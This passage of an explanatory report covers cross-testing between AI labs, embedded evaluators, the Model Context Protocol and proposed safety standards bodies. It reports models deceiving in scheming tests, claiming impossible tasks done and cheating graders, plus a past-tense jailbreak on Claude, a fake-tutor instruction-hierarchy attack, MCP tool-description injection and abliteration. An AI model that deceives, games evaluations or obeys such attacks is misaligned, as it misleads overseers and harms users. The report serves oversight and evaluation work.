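| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to deceive, each run 100 times | o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least; Opus 4 with reasoning and o4-mini did poorly |

An *instruction hierarchy* is the order in which a model should obey people: first the developer's rules, then those of the business that deploys the model, then the user's requests. OpenAI also tested this by having models play a maths tutor who was supposed to guide students without giving away answers. Flattery and far-fetched stories mostly failed. The most effective prompt was a calm message in which the user claimed to be a fellow tutor evaluating the teaching, which fooled all but one of the models.

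The jailbreak that most often worked on Claude was phrasing a harmful request in the past tense. Claude would refuse to explain how to do something harmful but might describe how people used to do it.

The refusals on factual questions are harder to judge. Suppose one model refuses 70 out of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong, while another answers all 100 and gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Both have the same ratio of right to wrong answers, as o3 and the Claude models roughly did on one of OpenAI's two tests. A doctor might prefer the cautious model and a quiz player the other, so whether a high refusal rate is good or bad depends on how the model is used.

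OpenAI designed the scheming scenarios with Apollo Research, an outside safety organisation. In one, a model gets an impossible programming task and can either admit it can't be done or claim to have finished. The two companies' models performed almost the same on average across all the scenarios.

### What the pilot couldn't show

These results are not a sound basis for ranking the six models, and both companies warned against precise comparisons. Each had built its tests around its own models. Anthropic's software handled tools in a way that suited Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI, by contrast, had developed nearly all its scheming scenarios by looking for ones that its own smaller reasoning models failed. Choosing scenarios this way tends to make those models look worse than others.

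Each company also controlled the scoring of its own tests. Hiding the models' names from Claude helped, but Claude could still have favoured answers that resembled its own. OpenAI's automatic grader made mistakes. In one prompt, a landlord who despised babies, old people and disabled people wanted a professional way to keep them out. The grader marked Sonnet 4's refusal as safe but failed Opus 4 for advising the landlord to use lawful criteria that apply equally to every applicant. OpenAI's researchers found such errors by reading many answers themselves, and concluded that the errors explained most of the apparent gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models.

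Anthropic couldn't use tests that depend on reading a model's private reasoning, because OpenAI's API didn't reveal it. OpenAI could read Claude's reasoning, and its report quotes it at length. OpenAI observed that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with lying even as it misled people. This comparison is useful to anyone who hopes to catch misbehaviour by monitoring written reasoning, and Anthropic could not have made it without access to o3's reasoning.

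The pilot also covered only models that were already on sale. GPT-5 wasn't available during the tests and came out before the results did.

Outside evaluators can make a fairer comparison without a deal between rivals. The start-up Gray Swan ran the same 25 scenarios on newer models from many developers to see how often they cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, xAI's Grok 4.7 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself. It has also developed tests with Nvidia, whose models it ranks. Those models did badly, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

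### What the companies took from it

OpenAI said that Anthropic's results largely confirmed its own findings and priorities. It valued the less conventional tests, such as those on whistleblowing, because they covered areas outside its usual focus. It also thought standard software for running such tests would make future exercises easier.

Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its models and improved its testing tools. But it expected close coordination with other developers to remain a small part of its safety testing, because such coordination takes a lot of organising and often requires expertise in unfamiliar models. Bowman and colleagues thought publishing the tests could help more people for less effort.

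Neither company named a safeguard it had changed or a launch it had delayed because of the pilot. OpenAI pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on misuse, sycophancy and hallucination, but GPT-5 came out in early August, probably too soon for the pilot to have influenced it much. The pilot showed that close competitors could publish unflattering findings about each other and remain willing to cooperate. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in a commercial dispute that August, it made an exception for safety evaluations.

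### The agreement discussed in 2026

The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on 21 September 2026 that the companies had later discussed a more formal arrangement. According to a summary by SBS News, the two companies and their lawyers had worked early that year on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each would have had API access to the other's commercial models and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* adds that the proposal excluded unreleased models.

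The ban on keeping data would presumably make it harder to use the tests as cover for adversarial distillation. It might also make the findings harder to check, if the testers had to delete the conversations they were based on.

News reports disagree about the outcome of the talks. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other's AI models* and Rai's (2026) *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* described them as continuing. Two days after Rai's article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that the deal had quietly died. SBS News, more cautiously, reported that someone familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before the Hugging Face attack in July, and that both companies declined to comment. Neither appears to have announced a deal since.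 The evidence supports only the claim that they came close to an agreement in early 2026. They may have signed it, abandoned it or left it unfinished.

Even a signed agreement would have had little bearing on that attack, because an internal prototype carried out most of it, and Anthropic would have had no right to test that model.

### Musk's proposal for peer review

On 15 September, Musk proposed at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that rival labs review one another's models before release. SBS News reports that Altman has instead supported independent evaluators inside each company, and that Amodei has worried that cooperation among leading developers could break antitrust law.

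Musk's proposal would cover new models before release, but not prototypes that a lab never intends to sell. Every reviewer would also learn how good a rival's next model is and roughly when it will arrive, which could make a close race more dangerous. xAI might gain more from this than the leading labs would, because its models are behind theirs.

Reviewers would have mixed motives too. A lab could delay a rival's launch by raising doubts, or go easy on a rival that was about to review its own model. The workload might be heavy. If six labs each released a model every two months and reviewed all the others, each would do 30 reviews a year, or one about every 12 days. A small panel of reviewers for each model would reduce the work, but someone would have to choose the panel and decide what happens when a reviewer objects.

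### METR at Anthropic

In 2025 the outside evaluator METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees. In his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators more continuous access, similar to an employee's. On the same day, Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this commitment.

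Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving the outside evaluator METR employee-level access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the internal design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

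METR will publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto the findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them. These terms look better than what the labs first wanted. CNA reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on.

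METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers:

- *Tier one*: the evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- *Tier two*: it gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator may challenge publicly.
- *Tier three*: it has access like an employee's and publication rights similar to those in tier two.

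SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in tier one and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need both expertise and independence, so they shouldn't own Anthropic shares or depend on the company financially. Accenture meets these criteria less clearly than METR, because it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude.

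### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It signed them partly to meet its commitments under the White House accord that several developers signed in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier published principles for outside assessors. One principle is that the company gets time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them.

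The terms differ a good deal. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of them from the organisations' own announcements. In the table, a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of a model from partway through its training. *Reinforcement learning* is training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task.

| Evaluator | Task | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
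| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | Reports expected under OpenAI's general protocol, which includes a disclosure period |
| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; selected models, tests, results, safety documents and researchers | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
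| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models to monitor and debug training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings made public |

Apollo has the most precisely defined task. It will check four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's controls, that models don't attempt this even in demanding tests, that they haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo has a right to publish, but it can't use what employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can report any refusal to confirm something and explain how that limits the conclusions.

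METR can set its own priorities within the one training run it will study. OpenAI acknowledged that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. The two have also provisionally agreed on a wider study of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope. Transluce may return for about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models and to information about how test results affect release decisions.

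Many safety researchers think these terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

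Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual members of an assessor's team. (The magazine isn't neutral, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Mowshowitz welcomes the projects and the choice of evaluators, but notes that none of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also quotes Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired. Balesni saw auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised so much more. OpenAI reportedly fired the three over how they shared information during an outside collaboration. They therefore have a grievance, but they also know how the company handles such work.

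The critics are right that OpenAI offers less access than Anthropic. Six people at Anthropic can use roughly the same systems as its risk teams, while each of OpenAI's assessors has a limited task and sees only selected material. OpenAI introduced this weaker arrangement two months after Altman's quick pledge, which had looked like the start of a race to the top. Few customers are likely to know how the two companies' arrangements differ.

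### Rivals and evaluators compared

Rivals have expertise that is hard to find elsewhere, because they have trained frontier models themselves. They also have the resources to run very large tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments. But Anthropic's trouble with tools in the pilot shows how a skilled tester can struggle with an unfamiliar model, whereas an evaluator inside the company can ask the people who built it.

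Embedded evaluators are in short supply, and they can face more material than they can review. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' reports were often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". METR now has to staff projects at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Working at both lets it compare the two companies, but any blind spot it has will affect both.

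Neither arrangement guarantees independence. A competitor has a strong motive to find faults and perhaps to exaggerate them, although it may hold back if its own models will be tested next. An evaluator has no competing model to promote, but the developer chose it and can decline to invite it back. Financial pressure may be weaker for METR, which announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Goodfire's independence is less clear. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, which suggests it values its independence, but its work for OpenAI resembles a contractor's more than an auditor's.

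*Confidentiality* is a strong reason to use outside evaluators. A lab won't show a competitor its training code, and even if the competitor deleted every file, its staff might remember what they saw. A lab can show more to a non-profit that doesn't build frontier models, but this makes the non-profit a target for thieves. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Evaluators' staff may also change jobs, so OpenAI's protocol includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

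The evaluator may also want to keep its test questions secret, since a developer that sees them in advance could train a model to pass. Google DeepMind has taken part in a pilot in which Google couldn't see the evaluator's prompts, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Hiding prompts this way could also help when rival developers test each other's models, since each has a commercial reason to hide its best tests.

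The largest difference is in access. Cross-testing through an API can reveal how a released model behaves, but not how the developer trained it or whether anyone ignored a warning. For example, a competitor with access to commercial models would not have seen OpenAI's internal alert in June 2026. A team with access like METR's at Anthropic might have seen it, either in the internal systems or through a worried employee. Of OpenAI's four new projects, Apollo's is the most likely to uncover something similar, because it covers attempts at subversion during internal use. But if Apollo learned of an alert only from an employee, it could not publish the information unless OpenAI confirmed it or other evidence turned up.

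## Common standards and industry bodies

OpenAI defended the limits on its outside assessors partly by citing a lack of industry standards. The leading developers have agreed on standards for other things. Their chatbots all connect to outside software through one protocol, which Anthropic wrote and OpenAI adopted about four months later. They have been much slower to agree on safety. By December 2026 they had a plan for a standards body, two new voluntary agreements with governments, and an older set of promises that several companies hadn't kept.

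### The Model Context Protocol

A chatbot is more useful if it can check a calendar or search a company's files. Until late 2024, developers usually had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI product and outside service. Five products and 20 services would need 100 connectors. If they all follow the same standard, each product and each service needs only one piece of software, or 25 in all.

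Anthropic published such rules in November 2024 as the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP). A small program called a *server* presents a service, such as a calendar, in a standard form. The AI product contains a *client* that exchanges messages with the server. Suppose a user wants Claude to book a dentist's appointment on a free afternoon:

1. The client connects to the calendar's server and requests a list of what it offers.
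2. The server returns a list of tools, such as "find free time" and "add event", with a description of each and the inputs it needs.
3. The model reads the descriptions, picks a tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The client sends this request to the server, often after the user has approved it, and the server returns the free afternoons.
5. The model reads the result, then either uses another tool or answers the user.

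None of these steps depends on who made the model, so the same calendar server also works with ChatGPT or Gemini.

OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would support Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP). Google did so in April, and Microsoft built the protocol into Copilot and Windows. Programmers had already written many MCP servers, which ChatGPT's users could reach as soon as OpenAI supported the protocol. OpenAI could therefore benefit without trusting Anthropic or waiting for Google to adopt it. Anthropic benefited too, because online services had more reason to build MCP servers if ChatGPT's users could also reach them. The protocol was free to use, and adopting it didn't require a company to reveal how it trained its models.

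In the framework of Askell and colleagues, a company that cooperates while its rival defects normally loses something, but a company benefited from adopting MCP even if its rivals didn't. There was also little risk of cheating, because a product that ignores the protocol's basic rules fails to connect.

Rivals still faced the risk that Anthropic might change the protocol to suit Claude. In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after widely shared software. Anthropic founded the Agentic AI Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block, with backing from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The foundation's board controls the budget and decides which projects to accept, but MCP's maintainers still make the technical decisions. Anyone can publicly propose a change, and a group of core maintainers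 from several companies decides whether to accept it. The donation reduced Anthropic's control, but the company kept some influence because the lead maintainers, who can veto changes, came from Anthropic.

Companies adopted MCP faster than its security improved. The first version had no standard way for a server on the internet to check who was connecting to it, and Anthropic added one only in March 2025. A malicious server can also hide instructions in its tool descriptions, such as telling the model to copy the user's private messages. Researchers demonstrated this attack in spring 2025, when large companies were already adopting the protocol. A connector is useful immediately, while the harm from poor security comes later and may fall on someone else.

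This problem is worse for safety standards. Delaying a release for extra tests hurts a lab immediately, and the lab can't tell from using a rival's product whether the rival ran the same tests, so someone has to check.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives proposed that governments share some oversight duties with the companies through a common framework for setting standards, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Dario Amodei published his September essay calling for coordination on testing and auditing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that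 it was working with Anthropic and Google to create one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

Nine days later, details of the plan emerged in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* summarises its proposed functions:

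- *Testing*: support outside organisations that test models before release.
- *Incidents*: write guidelines for reporting safety and security problems.
- *Auditors*: set the qualifications that independent auditors of models and labs must have.
- *Promises*: define what the labs' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice.

The working group disagreed about whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US government already does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members thought the centre lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

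The companies took their model from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a non-profit that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded mostly by their fees. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and sets the tests that brokers must pass. It is a self-regulator, but it has considerable legal support that SAFA would not have.

| | FINRA | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
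| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all firms that deal in securities with the American public | No legal duty to join |
| Government oversight | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves its rules and hears appeals | None |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions and lifetime bans | Not set out |
| Board | More members from outside the industry than from inside | Not announced |

A broker who breaks FINRA's rules can lose the right to work as a broker, whereas a developer that broke SAFA's rules could presumably leave SAFA. Even with its powers, FINRA doesn't always catch the worst offenders. In 2009 a committee set up by its board found that its examiners had missed chances to uncover the financier Allen Stanford's multi-billion-dollar fraud, despite several warnings.

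The labs had originally wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). Asianet Newsable reports that the White House had told the companies to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. Requiring consensus first is strange, since a government is most useful when companies can't agree.

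The people considered for chief executive included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who had been Joe Biden's science adviser. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was on the shortlist for chair. Two of the possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, would bring great expertise but also obvious conflicts of interest. Barnes founded METR, which might need SAFA's approval as an auditor. Christiano advises the government's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation.

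The companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As of early December, neither they nor any established news outlet appears to have announced or reported a launch, so SAFA is best treated as a plan. Hassabis may now have more time to promote it. He gave up running Google's AI work in August and intends to do more on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

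### The White House accord

While SAFA remained a plan, the developers signed two agreements with governments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan built around independent audits and internal controls, and as a sign that the United States would stick with self-regulation. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

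It originally lacked dates as well. The chairs of Trump's AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). CNA lists what the companies undertook to do, as the White House described it:

| Deadline | Undertaking |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
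| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting in place controls that watch for models entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The second item is plainly a response to the break-ins of that summer. It also applies to xAI, which has few other safety agreements with its rivals.

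Four weeks is very little time to hire an auditor for a frontier lab, unless the company has already chosen one. No common body has yet set qualifications for these auditors, which is one of the things SAFA is supposed to do. A company could therefore meet the deadline by hiring a firm with little experience of frontier models and giving it a narrow task. It isn't clear whether any of OpenAI's four evaluators counts as its external auditor. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share minimum standards or each write their own.

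Still, the deadlines make the accord more useful because anyone can ask Meta on 1 January whether it has hired an auditor, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

### The Paris call

The second agreement came out of a meeting hosted by Emmanuel Macron on 9 November, at the start of the Paris Peace Forum. Its signatories include governments, which also took on duties, and several smaller developers.

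Government websites give different lists of signatories to the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and notes that the declaration was open to new endorsements. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out Sakana AI, a Japanese developer. The wording also varies slightly. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text does not.

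| | White House accord | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers that signed | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other signatories | Nvidia | Six to nine governments, and smaller companies including Cohere, Mistral and Hugging Face |
| Main duties of developers | Internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, be able to shut models down, share warnings |
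| Deadlines | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | None in law; a board committee reviews compliance | None specified |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies on both lists, and Amazon is on neither. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the day after the meeting that Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had taken part in the discussions.

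The duty on shutdowns is probably the most valuable one in the Paris call. Developers promised mechanisms for stopping models within their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers unreleased prototypes like the one in the Hugging Face attack. However, a developer that can shut a model down might not do so, and OpenAI could already have stopped that evaluation in June.

Other duties are less strict. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing practices, so a company could argue that its current arrangements are enough. They also acknowledged the danger of *abliteration* (altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing harmful requests) but didn't promise any particular remedy. The strictest language is a joint promise to comply with rigorous safety standards set or recognised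 by national authorities, though its strength is limited by the standards those authorities adopt.

Some of the commitments would help rivals directly. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold tests and results. They also recognised the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between companies. But the wording doesn't oblige a company to warn its rivals, and neither does the Frontier Model Forum's agreement.

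CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. BetaKit adds that it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments, or how much they can achieve without the United States, China, Google and Meta.

On 4 December, King Charles III launched another voluntary text, the Dumfries House Principles, at Buckingham Palace. Executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia attended. The National reports that the principles call for developers and users of AI to share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but that they aren't meant to shape regulation.

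### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The Paris call cites an earlier agreement, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, as part of its groundwork. Sixteen companies signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level.

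By March 2025, METR had counted 12 companies with published policies of this kind, or 60% of those that had signed. All the leading American developers were among them, though xAI had published only a draft, for future models it wasn't yet developing. xAI said it would finish the document within three months and took about six. Mistral, which wasn't among the 12, signed the Paris call the following year.

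The deadline evidently helped, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published their documents in the days before the Paris summit or as it opened. A promise to publish by a certain date is easy to check, and a company that misses the date risks some embarrassment.

The other promises have been harder to judge. Each company chose its own thresholds, so outsiders can't say with much confidence whether a company has crossed them. The companies also promised to be open about how they applied the commitments, and the 60 British lawmakers who criticised Google DeepMind over Gemini 2.5 Pro accused it of breaking that promise. Google faced no penalty beyond the criticism. If the White House accord follows the same pattern, most of the six companies will hire an auditor roughly on time, and the dispute will be about what the auditor is allowed to see.

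### The charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, thinks the largest labs shouldn't be writing these standards. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published the day after Amodei's essay, he accepted that AI needs guardrails but called the large labs' plans "a cartel by any other name", because a few companies would set the rules for everyone and decide how fast the technology advances.

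Gomez offered two precedents. In 1975 the SEC gave three credit-rating agencies a special status without publishing criteria for other firms to earn it. Companies paid the agencies to grade their bonds. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies with that status, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. In his second precedent, from 1985, carmakers won an exemption from European competition rules after arguing that modern cars were so complex and dangerous that manufacturers needed control over who sold and serviced them.

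The first example is more complicated than Gomez suggests, because unpublished criteria weren't the only thing that kept the market small. The SEC recognised four more rating agencies in the 1980s and 1990s, but mergers brought the number back down to three. His point about fees does apply well to AI, because if each lab picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

A smaller AI developer might fear something like what happened to Hydrolevel, a new competitor in the American market for a boiler safety device. In 1971 an executive at the leading maker of the device also held a senior post on the engineering society committee that interpreted the relevant safety code. He helped arrange an official letter implying that Hydrolevel's device was unsafe, and his company's salesmen showed it to customers. Hydrolevel failed. The harm came from letting a competitor interpret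 a sensible safety code. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held the engineering society itself liable.

Gomez has commercial reasons for his position. Cohere sells AI to banks, telecoms companies and governments, many of which would like an alternative to Silicon Valley. In April 2026 it agreed to buy the German developer Aleph Alpha, in a deal that would value the combined company at around $20 billion, according to Fortune (2026), a small fraction of Anthropic's value. But his support for standards seems genuine, since Cohere signed both the Seoul commitments and the Paris call. *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports that he wants solutions to come from the public and governments, in consultation with industry, and regards Amodei's request for looser antitrust rules as a red flag. He also praised Trump for opposing self-regulation.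 Two weeks later, Trump signed a self-regulatory accord with six companies.

The developers' best reply is that they asked for government oversight and didn't get it. On this account, a private body is their second choice, and waiting for the US government would leave the industry without common standards while its models break into other people's systems. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council in September that he wanted national and international standards, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to keep governments out permanently. This reply answers the accusation about motives fairly well, but not the structural complaint, because a body run by three dominant companies can exclude competitors even if nobody intends it to.

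### Which design choices would help

Open membership is the simplest remedy. SAFA could publish its criteria and admit any developer that met them, something the SEC failed to do with rating agencies for decades. But a company that can join may still be unable to afford compliance. A required audit that cost $5 million, for example, would equal 5% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $100 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace.

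SAFA could deal with this by charging fees in proportion to revenue and applying the costly duties only to models with dangerous capabilities. A small company selling a translation model would then have little to do, while one with a model as good at hacking as Mythos would face the full set of tests, and it should, because its size doesn't make the model any safer.

An *outside board* would address the boiler problem. FINRA's rule that outsiders must outnumber insiders is a reasonable minimum, and Brookings argues that governments and civil society should help set standards and that the standards should be enforceable. The board would also need to control the money. Every member could pay into a common fund, which the board would use to pay the auditor it assigns to each lab. The US Senate voted for a similar scheme for credit ratings in 2010, but Congress put the idea off for further study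 in the final law. Assigning auditors would be harder in AI because so few organisations can do the work, and METR already has projects at two of the likely members.

Public tests would let Cohere see whether a standard measured danger or merely favored the way Google builds its models. SAFA could publish its methods, every member's results and retired questions, but keep current questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them. It would also need an appeals process that competitors don't control, for developers who dispute a result.

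None of this fully addresses Gomez's complaint about the pace of AI. Requiring every model to pass a particular test slows all the members down, and if members also control how long the test takes, they have some control over the industry's speed.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Developers may ignore a private body that can't penalize them, as happened with parts of the Seoul commitments. SAFA's members could give it power, for example if Google's cloud refused to host models that lacked its certificate. That would work quickly, but Gomez fears exactly this, because a competitor would be deciding whether Cohere could reach its customers. FINRA can use strong penalties partly because a broker who thinks it has acted unfairly can appeal to the SEC and then to a court. Without a similar public authority to hear appeals, SAFA would become more dangerous to smaller rivals as it became more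 effective.

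## How rivals' behaviour enters safety policies

Until a body such as SAFA can enforce common standards, each developer writes most of its own safety rules and publishes them in a *safety framework*. The framework lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company will apply to models that have them. Some frameworks include a *competitor clause*, which makes the company's duties depend on what its rivals do. A clause may let a developer relax its safeguards if a rival is careless, or require more caution if the developer is well ahead.

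### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The best-known competitor clause is in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018, not in a safety framework. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

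The Charter doesn't name anyone to estimate a rival's odds of building AGI within two years or to judge whether that rival is safety-conscious, and OpenAI wouldn't have to publish its reasoning. The promise to stop competing also works best when one company is clearly ahead. If OpenAI and Anthropic each had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years, OpenAI could argue that Anthropic wouldn't get there first. It would then have no duty to stop, even though the promise was meant to prevent a close race.

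In 2023 OpenAI still cited the clause as one of the ways it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company without repeating the promise. Desmarais (2026) notes the omission in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply even if no rival is ahead, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to any specific action. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

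### Permission to lower safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. If another developer releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first meet four conditions:

- It has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- It judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
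- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards stronger than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

An internal safety group advises on such decisions, and the chief executive or a delegate makes them. The board can reverse them.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause could allow this, but it would still require OpenAI to keep some safeguards. The bigger problem may be that the normal requirements are vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, points out that OpenAI didn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Without that detail, outsiders would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had lowered its standard.

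Google DeepMind's clause is broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It didn't promise to announce a decision not to adopt them.

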